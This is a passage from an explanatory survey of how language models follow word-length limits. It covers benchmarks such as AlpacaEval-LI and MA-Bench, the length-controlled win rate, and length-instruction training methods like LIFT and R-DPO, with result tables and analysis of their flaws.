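Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked models to write a short essay while following up to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a required first word, a required closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules tested. The table gives the share of essays that satisfied every rule.

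| Model (July 2026) | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 and 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

At 80 rules, almost no essays were still fully correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote three fully correct essays out of 160, and Qwen 27B wrote one. No model wrote any at 120 or more rules.

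Some of this collapse is arithmetic, since a model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would satisfy all of them less than 2% of the time. But Eliav also checked the five permanent rules by themselves and found the same collapse by 80 rules, so the growing list made models worse at following those five too. The published figures don't show how often models missed the word-count range.

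When developers set a default length in the system prompt, it may be one rule among dozens, and the placement of those rules can affect how many the model follows. In a test with 160 rules, the effect of moving them all from the system prompt to the user's message varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 6.6 percentage points more of the rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash 8.7 points fewer, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

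### Ranges and limits in 2026

The better models of 2026 consistently obey a stated length range when the text is short and there are few other rules. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked models that can process images to write critiques about as long as human ones, which averaged 54 words. Without a stated range, the models wrote three to seven times as much. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B kept to the requested range in every critique, while three weaker models did so less than half the time. The study concludes that models with greater general capability obey better.

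That conclusion doesn't hold for longer work. In *MA-Bench* (October 2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues had 20 models read ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and write a planning brief. The prompt named twelve analytical steps and stated a limit of 3,000 words. They cut off anything beyond it before grading.

| Model (October 2026) | Average length before cutting, in words | Briefs over the limit |
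|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 10 of 30 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3,315 | 23 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

The average for Claude Fable 5.1 is low only because a content filter cut off nine of its briefs, some after about 100 words. Across all 20 models, 289 of 660 briefs (44%) broke the limit. Eleven models broke it more than half the time and seven never did.

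Claude Opus 5 is larger than Claude Sonnet 5 and wrote better briefs, but it almost always overran, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Google's models showed the opposite pattern, with the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash overrunning every time. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest for content even though most of its briefs were cut off before the end. Whether a model keeps to a long limit evidently depends on something other than general ability, perhaps on how its developer trained it. The request to cover twelve steps also encourages longer briefs, and some models seem to have followed it at the expense of the limit.

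The seven models that never broke the limit stayed well below it, with average lengths from about 1,660 to 2,420 words. The longest of GPT-6 Astra's 50 briefs was 2,504 words. Stopping early makes sense for a model that can't count its own words precisely, although it leaves some of the allowed space unused.

Developers can enforce a length limit outside the model when exceeding it would break something. *Scriptorium* (2026) describes a search platform for digital libraries with seven AI agents, each with a length limit in its prompt. For five agents, the developers rely on the model to comply, because only a human reader sees the text. The other two write search suggestions that appear as buttons, and a program cuts every suggestion to seven words.

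## Comparing models at a requested length

Researchers also use word limits when comparing models, to reduce the effect of a judge's preference for long answers. Length-instructed evaluation adds a limit to every prompt and counts any answer that exceeds it as a loss. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* introduced the approach in 2024 with two benchmarks, AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI (LI for "length-instructed").

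### How the two benchmarks work

Meta's researchers dropped the three AlpacaEval prompts that already stated a length, which left 802. For each prompt, they collected the answers that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, three strong models of the time, had given without a length limit. The word count of the shortest answer became the limit, and that answer became the baseline a tested model has to beat.

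The tested model receives the original prompt preceded by a length limit, such as "Answer the following instruction using 180 words or less." A program then counts the words in its answer. If the count exceeds the limit, the answer loses, whatever its content. Otherwise, GPT-4 picks the better of that answer and the baseline answer. GPT-4 is given the original prompt without the limit.

Suppose the three models answer the request for information about Coco Gauff in 324, 219 and 180 words. The shortest answer becomes the baseline, and its length, 180 words, becomes the limit. A tested model that writes 181 words loses. If it writes 120 words, the judge compares that answer with the 180-word baseline without seeing the length limit.

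Hiding the limit from the judge fits poorly with the reason for stating one, which was to have the model and the judge work to the same target. It does spare the judge from counting words, which many models do badly. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) asked 11 models how many words a sentence contained, and average accuracy fell below 20% for ten-word sentences. But a program could still enforce the limit even if the judge knew about it.

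MT-Bench-LI uses the same method with the 80 questions of MT-Bench, which cover eight areas, including writing, mathematics and coding. Meta's researchers used only the first turn of each conversation and sampled three limits per question, for 240 prompts. Some questions received the same limit more than once, and Xie and Lee had 175 prompts left after merging the duplicates.

### Results from 2024

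The table shows how often models exceeded the AlpacaEval-LI limits, first with the ordinary prompts and then with prompts that stated the limit.

| Model | Over the limit, limit not stated | Over the limit, limit stated | Average words, not stated → stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 91.1% | 46.1% | 324 → 182 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% | 277 → 187 |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 39.0% | 282 → 180 |
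| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% | 219 → 183 |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% | 223 → 158 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 84.2% | 10.2% | 302 → 154 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.6% | 7.0% | 303 → 145 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 84.8% | 28.2% | 296 → 162 |

Every model wrote less when the prompt stated a limit, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still exceeded it in 37% to 49% of cases. These figures are out of date. In 2026 tests of short critiques, the better current models kept to a short length range almost every time.

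The first column also shows how often each model wrote the baseline answer. Without a stated limit, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large stay within the baseline's length only when their own answer was the shortest of the three. That happened on 8.9% of prompts for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the three, 42.2% for Claude 3 Opus and 50.3% for Mistral Large. The shares add up to 101.4%, which is consistent with a few ties.

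Meta's researchers defend the quality of this baseline by citing the three models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, which were 50%, 40.5% and 32.7%. Their paper later criticises this measure. The uncorrected win rates were 50%, 29.1% and 21.4%.

### Obedience and quality in one score

Because an answer over the limit always loses, every win comes from an answer that kept to it. The win rate is therefore a product of two numbers:

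$$W = (1 - V) \times Q$$

Here $W$ is the win rate, $V$ is the violation rate, and $Q$ is the share of compliant answers that the judge preferred to the baseline. The paper reports $W$ and $V$, so $Q = W/(1-V)$. GPT-4o kept to the limit in 61.0% of its answers and won with 35.7%, so it won with 35.7/61.0 = 58.5% of its compliant answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval-LI win rate (*W*) | Wins among compliant answers (*Q*) | MT-Bench-LI win rate (*W*) | Wins among compliant answers (*Q*) |
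|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 38.5% | 42.9% | 28.5% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o | 35.7% | 58.5% | 30.2% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 32.9% | 52.2% | 33.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 29.9% | 55.5% | 28.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 29.2% | 57.6% | 27.5% | 49.3% |
| Mistral Large | 28.8% | 35.0% | 27.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
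| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 11.3% | 15.7% | 11.9% | 19.3% |

Llama-3-70B-Instruct has the highest win rate on AlpacaEval-LI, but among answers that follow the length instruction, it ranks fifth, behind GPT-4o. Mistral Large and the April version of GPT-4 Turbo have nearly the same win rate. Mistral Large usually followed the length instruction but usually lost on content, while GPT-4 Turbo won most of the comparisons in which it followed the instruction and automatically lost the other half because it didn't.

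$Q$ doesn't measure quality alone either, because it covers different prompts for each model. GPT-4o's $Q$ comes from 61% of the prompts and Llama-3-70B-Instruct's from 90%. The April version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit most often on prompts with limits above 200 words, so its $Q$ depends more on the prompts with short limits.

The published figures only give a range for the win rate GPT-4o would have had if it had obeyed every limit. It ran over in 39.0% of its answers. Its win rate would stay at 35.7% if none of those answers had won after being shortened, and would be 74.7% if all of them had. The same calculation for Llama-3-70B-Instruct gives 38.5% to 48.7%. The ranges overlap, so the benchmark doesn't show which model writes better answers at these lengths.

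A researcher could compare two models only on the prompts where both met the requested length, or let each model retry until it does. *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a retry procedure that gives the model the number of words to add or delete, and reports that Llama 3.1 met the stated length almost every time within five rounds. A researcher could also grade only the text within the limit, as MA-Bench does, so that an answer that runs one word over loses that word instead of the whole comparison.

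Reporting length compliance and quality separately shows when one improves at the expense of the other. Xie and Lee turned MT-Bench-LI into a test of exact word counts and scored each model both on hitting the count and on answer quality, as rated by a judge. With a plain instruction, GPT-4.1 hit the exact count 9.7% of the time and scored 4.84 for quality. A prompt that made it count down as it wrote raised compliance to 74.9% but lowered quality to 4.06. A combined win rate would have hidden that loss in quality behind the gain in compliance. The two measures can also rank models differently. When Zhang and colleagues compared LIFEBench scores with a leaderboard of human votes, o3-mini was far ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on length but behind it on votes.

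The combined score $W$ is the right measure when the length limit is strict, as when a page layout has room for only 180 words and an answer of 181 words doesn't fit. If a reader says "180 words or less" but means "keep it fairly short", $W$ exaggerates the difference between a model that runs slightly over and one that doesn't.

### The length-controlled alternative

Before length-instructed evaluation, the standard way to take length out of a ranking was the length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues. They leave the prompts alone and fit a regression to the judge's verdicts on ordinary answers:

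$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi_m \gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The first term, $\theta_m$, is the strength of model $m$ relative to the baseline. The second is the effect of length. Here $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the model's answer and the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap between them, and $\phi_m$ measures how strongly that gap affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large gap has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of prompt $x$. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and average the resulting probabilities over all prompts.

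"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tests its length correction by prompting models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models.

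*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that developers can still manipulate AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. Meta's researchers took a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that they had trained to obey length limits, added a limit to each AlpacaEval prompt and rescaled all the limits by a common factor. Changing only this factor moved the model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. At the best setting, the model scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a much stronger model on that leaderboard.

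Dubois and colleagues had already reported swings larger than six points two months earlier. The length-controlled win rate moved by 9.7 points for GPT-4 Turbo and by about 12 for both Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 between the concise and the detailed prompt. They presented the correction as much harder to game than the raw win rate, but not as immune to gaming.

Some of the change in a model's score across lengths may be legitimate. The regression removes the judge's response to length, but an answer much shorter than usual also leaves things out, and a fair score should fall when it does. This would explain a drop at very short limits. However, a developer can still try several lengths and submit the best one. In a length-instructed benchmark, the tester sets the same length for every model.

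*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) challenges the length-controlled win rate by comparing it with human choices. It also introduces AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that adjusts the baseline instead of the tested model. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a reference answer to each prompt in each of five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words, and the benchmark compares each tested answer with the reference from the same band. The table shows win rates for GPT-4 Turbo under three prompts.

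| What the prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo for | People, ordinary baseline | Judge, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled | People, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concise answer | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| A detailed answer | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| A detailed, relevant and logical answer | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

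Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable because the third column differs from the first by 24, 7 and 17 points. That comparison is unfair, since the length-controlled win rate isn't meant to predict what people choose when the lengths differ. It should be compared with the fourth column, which shows what people choose when lengths are similar, and there the gaps are only 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The correction is still rough, particularly for the third prompt, but it's much more accurate than they suggest.

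Matching lengths also shows how much of the gain from a training method comes from longer answers. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of the Tülu 2 model before and after DPO training. Win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the ordinary baseline, but by only 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against the length-matched one. Length therefore accounted for between a sixth and a third of the apparent improvement.

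### Length below the limit

Meta's researchers claim that their approach allows comparisons "without length bias", because "simply increasing model response length" leads to a violation. This is true once a response exceeds the limit.

A judge biased toward longer answers can still favour them when every answer is within the limit. The limit equals the length of the baseline's answer, so a compliant answer is never longer than the baseline's. Such a judge will therefore favour the baseline whenever the tested model stops well short of the limit, and this disadvantage disappears only if the model writes close to the limit. Two models with equally good content would score differently if one wrote 110 words and the other 178.

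There are signs that the effect exists, but its size is uncertain. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise answers cut its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 22.9%. In the regression by Dubois and colleagues, length accounts for 19 of those 27 lost points. AlpacaEval-LI uses the same judging set-up, but its compliant answers presumably differ less in length from the baseline.

Mistral Large's results point the same way. It wrote about half of the baseline answers, and with equal quality and an impartial judge, it should have won about half of the comparisons with its own answers. But only 35.0% of its compliant answers won overall, so a 50% win rate against itself would imply a win rate of only about 20% against the other two models' answers, most of which came from Claude 3 Opus. That seems too low, since Mistral Large and Claude 3 Opus weren't far apart on AlpacaEval. Mistral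 Large's answers under a limit probably often lost to the answers it wrote freely, either because they were shorter or because the limit made it leave out something useful.

Training can teach a model to use more of the length it is allowed. The version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on stated limits averaged 161 words on AlpacaEval-LI, compared with 145 for the original, and exceeded fewer limits.

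A model that fills the requested length isn't necessarily gaming the judge. Hu and colleagues argue that judges prefer longer answers mainly because they contain more information. When they repeated a GPT-4 Turbo answer three times, or asked for an answer full of broad, unrelated details, the result won less than half of its comparisons with the original. An answer with more useful content won more often. People agreed with the judge. Even against a baseline from the same length band, they chose the concise answers only 29.6% of the time.

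A 200-word band works much like a limit, so this experiment is the closest available evidence on how the judge compares answers under a limit. It suggests that the judge still prefers fuller answers and that human raters do too. In these tests, the judge seems to reward extra content more than extra words. "180 words or less" can mean that the reader is happy with anything up to 180 words, which makes this preference reasonable, or that the reader wants the shortest adequate answer and 180 is the outer limit, which makes it a bias.

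The risk of padding also depends on the judge. Judges in the 2026 test with padded pairs differed in how much they favored filler, so two judges could rank the same compliant answers differently. Some researchers who state a length don't rely on that alone. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025), which tests a method for hitting a requested length, gives each model a target length taken from a reference answer and still calibrates its judge, GPT-4o mini, against length bias.

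A judge's possible bias toward longer answers within the limit matters more as models improve. When the violation rate is close to zero, automatic losses have almost no effect and $W$ is nearly equal to $Q$. The benchmark is then an ordinary judged comparison, except that no answer can be longer than the baseline. Testers could check for bias by plotting the win rate against the share of the limit that each compliant answer used. They could also tell the judge about the limit, or ask models for a range such as 160 to 180 words, which leaves much less room to gain by writing more.

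### Where the limits come from

AlpacaEval-LI bases its length limits on the answers of three chatbots from 2023 and 2024, although stating a length was meant to reflect the reader's situation. The chatbots' developers had tuned them on preferences like the ones that had led to long answers. Using the shortest of the three answers to set each limit partly counteracts this, and most of the limits are between 50 and 300 words. But if all three models wrote a lot for a prompt, its limit is high whether or not a reader would want that much.

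The choice of the three models also affects the ranking. Replacing Mistral Large with a wordier model would raise many of the limits, and how often a model breaks a limit depends on the limit's length. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, has trouble with limits above 200 words. The replacement would also change the baseline, half of which Mistral Large wrote.

The comparison still has some use because a limit taken from a real answer is achievable and is the same for every model. But a high score means a model answers well within limits set by other models' answers.

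## Training on preference pairs that carry a length limit

Many of the models that exceeded their limits on AlpacaEval-LI were probably trained on few prompts that stated a limit. Large developers rarely publish their training data, but Meta's researchers found few stated lengths in the preference datasets that were public in 2024. Their method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), adds limits to existing preference pairs. It needs no new answers or ratings, because a program can count the words in each answer and determine which one should be preferred under a given limit.

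### One pair becomes three

Suppose a rater preferred a 180-word answer to a 90-word answer. LIFT keeps this pair and adds two copies of it, each with a different word limit at the start of the prompt.

In one copy of the pair, the limit is the length of the longer answer plus ten words, here 190. Both answers fit, so the 180-word answer that the rater preferred still wins. In the other copy, the limit is a random number between the two lengths, say 130 words. The 180-word answer now exceeds the limit, so it becomes the loser.

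If the rater had preferred the 90-word answer, it would win in both copies. With a 190-word limit, both answers fit, so the rater's choice stands. With a 130-word limit, the answer the rater rejected is also too long.

| Rater preferred | Limit in the prompt | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180-word answer | None | 180 words | 90 words |
| 180-word answer | 190 words | 180 words | 90 words |
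| 180-word answer | 130 words | 90 words | 180 words |
| 90-word answer | None | 90 words | 180 words |
| 90-word answer | 190 words | 90 words | 180 words |
| 90-word answer | 130 words | 90 words | 180 words |

When the longer answer was the original winner, the model sees the same two answers with opposite labels, in prompts that differ only in the number. The DPO loss shows why this teaches it to read the number. Let $\rho = \left(q(y_{\text{short}})/q(y_{\text{long}})\right)^{\beta}$, where $q$ is again the factor by which training has made an answer more or less likely. A model that ignores the number has the same $\rho$ for both copies, and its combined loss on them is

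$$\log(1+\rho) + \log\left(1+\frac{1}{\rho}\right) \;\ge\; 2\log 2$$

A model that ignores the length limit can't lower the loss on these two copies, because its loss is smallest at $\rho = 1$, the value of $\rho$ before DPO begins. To lower the loss, the model has to make $\rho$ small when the limit is 190 and large when the limit is 130.

LIFT skips pairs whose lengths differ by fewer than ten words. The published rule has a small flaw, because the randomly drawn length limit can equal the longer answer's length. That answer then loses even though it meets the limit. With answers of 90 and 180 words, this happens about once in 91 draws.

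LIFT keeps the original pairs in the training mix so that the model also learns to handle prompts without a length limit, the kind most users write. But these pairs carry the raters' preferences, including any undeserved preference for length, so LIFT trains the default length on the same labels as ordinary DPO.

### What the training data contain

Meta's researchers took 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. Each pair consists of the answers that people ranked first and second for a prompt.

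| Original pairs | Number | New pairs with a limit | New pairs with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by fewer than 10 words | 223 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer answer preferred | 1,894 | 3,788 | 1,894 |
| Shorter answer preferred | 1,083 | 2,166 | 0 |
| Total | 3,200 | 5,954 | 1,894 |

The last column follows from the rule, which reverses a pair only if the longer answer had won. However, the 2024 version of *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports 1,083 reversed pairs. The 2025 version, published at the language-processing conference EMNLP, repeats that figure in an appendix.

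Either that sentence uses the wrong count, or the researchers swapped the counts for longer and shorter winners. The first is more likely, because with the counts in the table, the longer answer won 64% of the pairs that LIFT used, close to the 56% to 63% in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied. With the counts swapped, it would have won only 36%.

In the LIFT copies where both answers fit the limit, the longer one wins 1,894 of 2,977 times, again 64%, and it is always exactly ten words short of the limit. These pairs teach the model that an answer close to the limit usually beats a much shorter one. Where only the shorter answer fits, it always wins. LIFT thus trains the model to respect the limit but keeps the raters' preference for longer answers below it.

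This may explain why Llama-3-8B-Instruct used more of the allowed length after LIFT. Its answers to prompts with a limit averaged 161 words, compared with 143 after ordinary DPO. The average for Llama-2-70B-Chat changed less, from 135 words after DPO to 140 after LIFT.

### Results when the prompt states a limit

Meta's researchers trained four of the company's open Llama models. Two were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and two were chat models that Meta had already tuned on instructions. The researchers first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on either the 3,200 original pairs or all 9,154 pairs.

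For Llama-2-70B-Base, they also tested length-regularized DPO (R-DPO), the version by Park and colleagues with a penalty of $\alpha$ per token. The table shows results on AlpacaEval-LI, and its last column again gives the win rate among answers within the limit.

| Model | Training | Over the limit | Win rate | Wins among compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Base | DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
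| Llama-2-70B-Base | R-DPO, α = 0.1 | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-Base | LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 12.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | LIFT | 2.7% | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | LIFT | 6.1% | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LIFT | 3.1% | 25.6% | 26.4% |

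LIFT nearly tripled the win rate of Llama-2-70B-Base, mostly because fewer answers exceeded the length limit and lost automatically. Among answers within the limit, the share that won rose only from 13.5% to 14.6%, and it fell slightly for the two Llama 3 models. The comparison is rough because the DPO model kept within the limit on only about a third of the prompts. Still, it suggests that LIFT taught the models to obey limits without making them much better at writing short answers.

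The gain was smallest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already obeyed most limits and in that respect is the closest of the four to the better models of 2026. Its gain was clearer on MT-Bench-LI, though that benchmark is much smaller. Its win rate there was 20.0% after DPO and 26.3% after LIFT, and the share of its compliant answers that won rose from 25.4% to 29.5%.

R-DPO also addresses length, but it reduced violations by making the model write less in general. Llama-2-70B-Base trained with R-DPO averaged 187 words without a limit and 178 with one, while the ordinary DPO model averaged 211 and 216. The LIFT model went from 220 words without a limit to 151 with one. R-DPO's training pairs contained no limits, so the model had little chance to learn to obey them, and the length penalty did not make up for that.

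Meta's researchers report that they had to reverse the sign of the length term in the R-DPO loss. In Park and colleagues' version, that term reduces the weight of pairs in which the longer answer won, so reversing it should have made answers longer. Answers instead became shorter, and a larger $\alpha$ shortened them further. An earlier draft or the code probably had the opposite sign, which the reversal corrected.

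*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested R-DPO and a simple length penalty in repeated rounds of preference training. Both shortened answers less than the paper's proposed method did.

### Very short limits

To test limits that were rare in LIFT's training data, Meta's researchers multiplied every limit in AlpacaEval-LI by factors from 0.9 down to 0.1. At 0.1, nearly all the limits were below 50 words, while most limits in the training data were between 50 and 300.

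Llama-2-70B-Base trained with ordinary DPO broke almost every limit at the smallest factor, and R-DPO followed a similar trend. The LIFT model broke fewer than 10% of limits at every factor. On MT-Bench-LI it broke fewer than 20%, while DPO and R-DPO broke more than 80% once the factor fell below 0.6. The LIFT model evidently generalized beyond the limits in its training data.

A violation rate doesn't show whether the answer is still useful, though. In one published example, a user asked the LIFT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for help with handwriting. It wrote 456 words without a limit, and 12, 31 and 70 words with limits of 20, 40 and 80 words. The shortest answer, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!", contains no advice but counts as a success because it stays within the limit.

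A later test on school mathematics problems has the same weakness. Meta's researchers set each limit to between a tenth and nine-tenths of the length of a reference solution, so the shortest limits left little room for any working. The LIFT model never exceeded the limit, while the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes did. The researchers measured only length, not how often the answers were correct.

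### Why imitation was not enough

The results depend on the losing answers in the preference pairs. The LIFT models first learned to imitate only the preferred answers to prompts with length limits. After that stage, Llama-2-70B-Base still broke 46.7% of the limits in AlpacaEval-LI, and Llama-2-70B-Chat broke 50.5%, up from 28.2% before any of this training. DPO, which also uses the losing answers, then reduced the rates to 7.1% and 2.7%.

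An imitation example shows the model an answer that fits the limit but never one that is too long. *LARFT* found that imitation training made models worse at following short limits, and suggests that the lack of overlong examples is one reason. Another possible reason is that long answers contribute more to the training loss than short ones.

### Default length after LIFT

When prompts state no length, the results are less encouraging about LIFT's ability to remove length bias. The table compares ordinary DPO with LIFT on the standard versions of the two benchmarks, which have no length limits.

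| Model | Average words on AlpacaEval, DPO → LIFT | Average words on MT-Bench, DPO → LIFT | AlpacaEval win rate, DPO → LIFT | Length-controlled win rate, DPO → LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Base | 211 → 220 | 189 → 275 | 8.6% → 9.9% | 13.1% → 15.4% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 218 → 242 | 218 → 213 | 12.6% → 12.9% | 23.3% → 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 188 → 158 | 158 → 138 | 7.8% → 7.2% | 13.9% → 15.7% |
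| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 308 → 285 | 263 → 237 | 25.8% → 22.7% | 26.3% → 26.5% |

Compared with DPO, LIFT had no consistent effect on default response length. On AlpacaEval, responses were longer for both Llama 2 models and shorter for both Llama 3 models. On MT-Bench, they were 46% longer for Llama-2-70B-Base but slightly shorter for Llama-2-70B-Chat.

LIFT may not shorten the model's default responses, even though the shorter answer wins most of the pairs that carry a length limit. Those pairs state the limit as a number in the prompt. When a prompt has no number, the model can still follow what it learned from the original pairs, in which the longer answer usually won.

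The differences may come partly from other training choices. Meta's researchers chose when to stop training each model by its average win rate on prompts with and without length limits, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Stopping at a different point might have produced a different default length. With four models and no repeated runs, it is hard to separate the effect of LIFT from this kind of variation.

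An experiment in the 2025 version suggests that, at least for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on minimum rather than maximum lengths makes little difference to the default length. The researchers applied LIFT to prompts that asked for "at least" a given number of words. Without a length instruction, the resulting model averaged 289 words on AlpacaEval, compared with 285 for the version trained on maximums and 308 for the ordinary DPO version.

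The starting model and the training data seem to affect default length more than the choice between DPO and LIFT does. Llama-2-70B-Chat averaged 296 words on AlpacaEval before this training and 218 after imitation and DPO on the OpenAssistant pairs, without any limits. That 78-word drop is much larger than the 24-word difference between DPO and LIFT. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 303 words, and the same training barely changed its default length.

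The table shows no sign that LIFT causes a large loss of quality on ordinary prompts, but a small one is possible, so the researchers' conclusion that there is no loss is too strong. For each model, the ordinary win rate rose if LIFT made answers longer and fell if it made them shorter, as one would expect from a judge that favours length. The length-controlled win rate rose for three models but fell by 2.8 points for Llama-2-70B-Chat. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of ten, the average moved by at most 0.13. Cai and colleagues report that data of this kind harms a reward model's judgement of quality.

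Developers who want shorter responses by default still have to change the data or the reward. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a technical report on a small conversational model, says that answers and reasoning grew considerably longer during reinforcement learning. The developers controlled this with stronger length penalties in the reward. Repeatedly tightening and loosening the controls helped them improve accuracy while keeping answers shorter.

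### Other wordings and minimum lengths

The 2024 experiments, on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, stated every limit as a maximum word count in the same sentence template. They can't show whether a model would obey a limit phrased differently or measured in sentences. The 2025 version fills some of these gaps.

Meta's researchers tested the models on the 44 prompts in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, that set a maximum length. Half of the limits were in words and half in sentences, and their wording differed from the LIFT template. Llama-3-8B-Base violated 63.6% of the word limits after DPO and 16.7% after LIFT. Its violations of the sentence limits fell from 48.5% to 22.7%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved less, with violations falling from 31.8% to 25.8% for word limits and from 13.6% to 9.1% for sentence limits.

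What the models learned from one template therefore carried over only partly to other wordings. The same Llama-3-8B-Instruct model broke 3.1% of the limits on AlpacaEval-LI, where the wording matched its training. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because the two benchmarks also use different prompts and limits. The sample of 22 prompts of each kind is very small.

Training on minimum lengths also reduced violations. On AlpacaEval prompts with a minimum, violations fell from 19.8% after DPO to 3.2% after LIFT. On 36 IFEval prompts with a minimum, they fell from 30.6% to 19.4%. The researchers did not train on ranges such as 100 to 300 words.

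*Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Multiple Control Types* (2024) had already used reinforcement learning to train models to write summaries under four kinds of length limit, including minimums. On news summaries, "more than" limits were harder to meet than "less than" limits, because the requested lengths averaged 100 tokens and the reference summaries only 71. Training and choosing the best of several samples together cut the average error on "more than" from 41.9 to 6.0. With the same selection step, "less than" needed no further training.

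### Changing the rule to fit the answer

LIFT reverses a pair by choosing a limit that one answer breaks. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to any rule that has a clear opposite. Suppose a prompt asks for fewer than 200 words and the model has written answers of 150 and 250 words. The 150-word answer is preferred. If a language model rewrites the rule as "at least 200 words", the 250-word answer is preferred. Each pair of answers therefore gives two training pairs, and the preferred answer always follows every rule in its version of the prompt.

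If a prompt has six rules and one answer follows four of them while the other follows three, the usual approach marks the first as the winner. Training on that pair then teaches the model to break the two rules that the winner broke. The method avoids this by reversing those two rules in the prompt, so that the winner follows all six.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this approach beat DPO by 4.6 points on one benchmark of multi-turn conversations and by 2.5 on another. Those scores cover many kinds of rule, so the gain for length alone could be larger or smaller. Unlike LIFT, this approach doesn't use human judgements of which answer is better.

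*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses a language model to tighten a rule instead of reversing it, for example by changing "less than 10" to "less than 7". An answer that obeyed the old rule may break the new one, much as a 180-word answer fails when LIFT sets the limit at 130 words.

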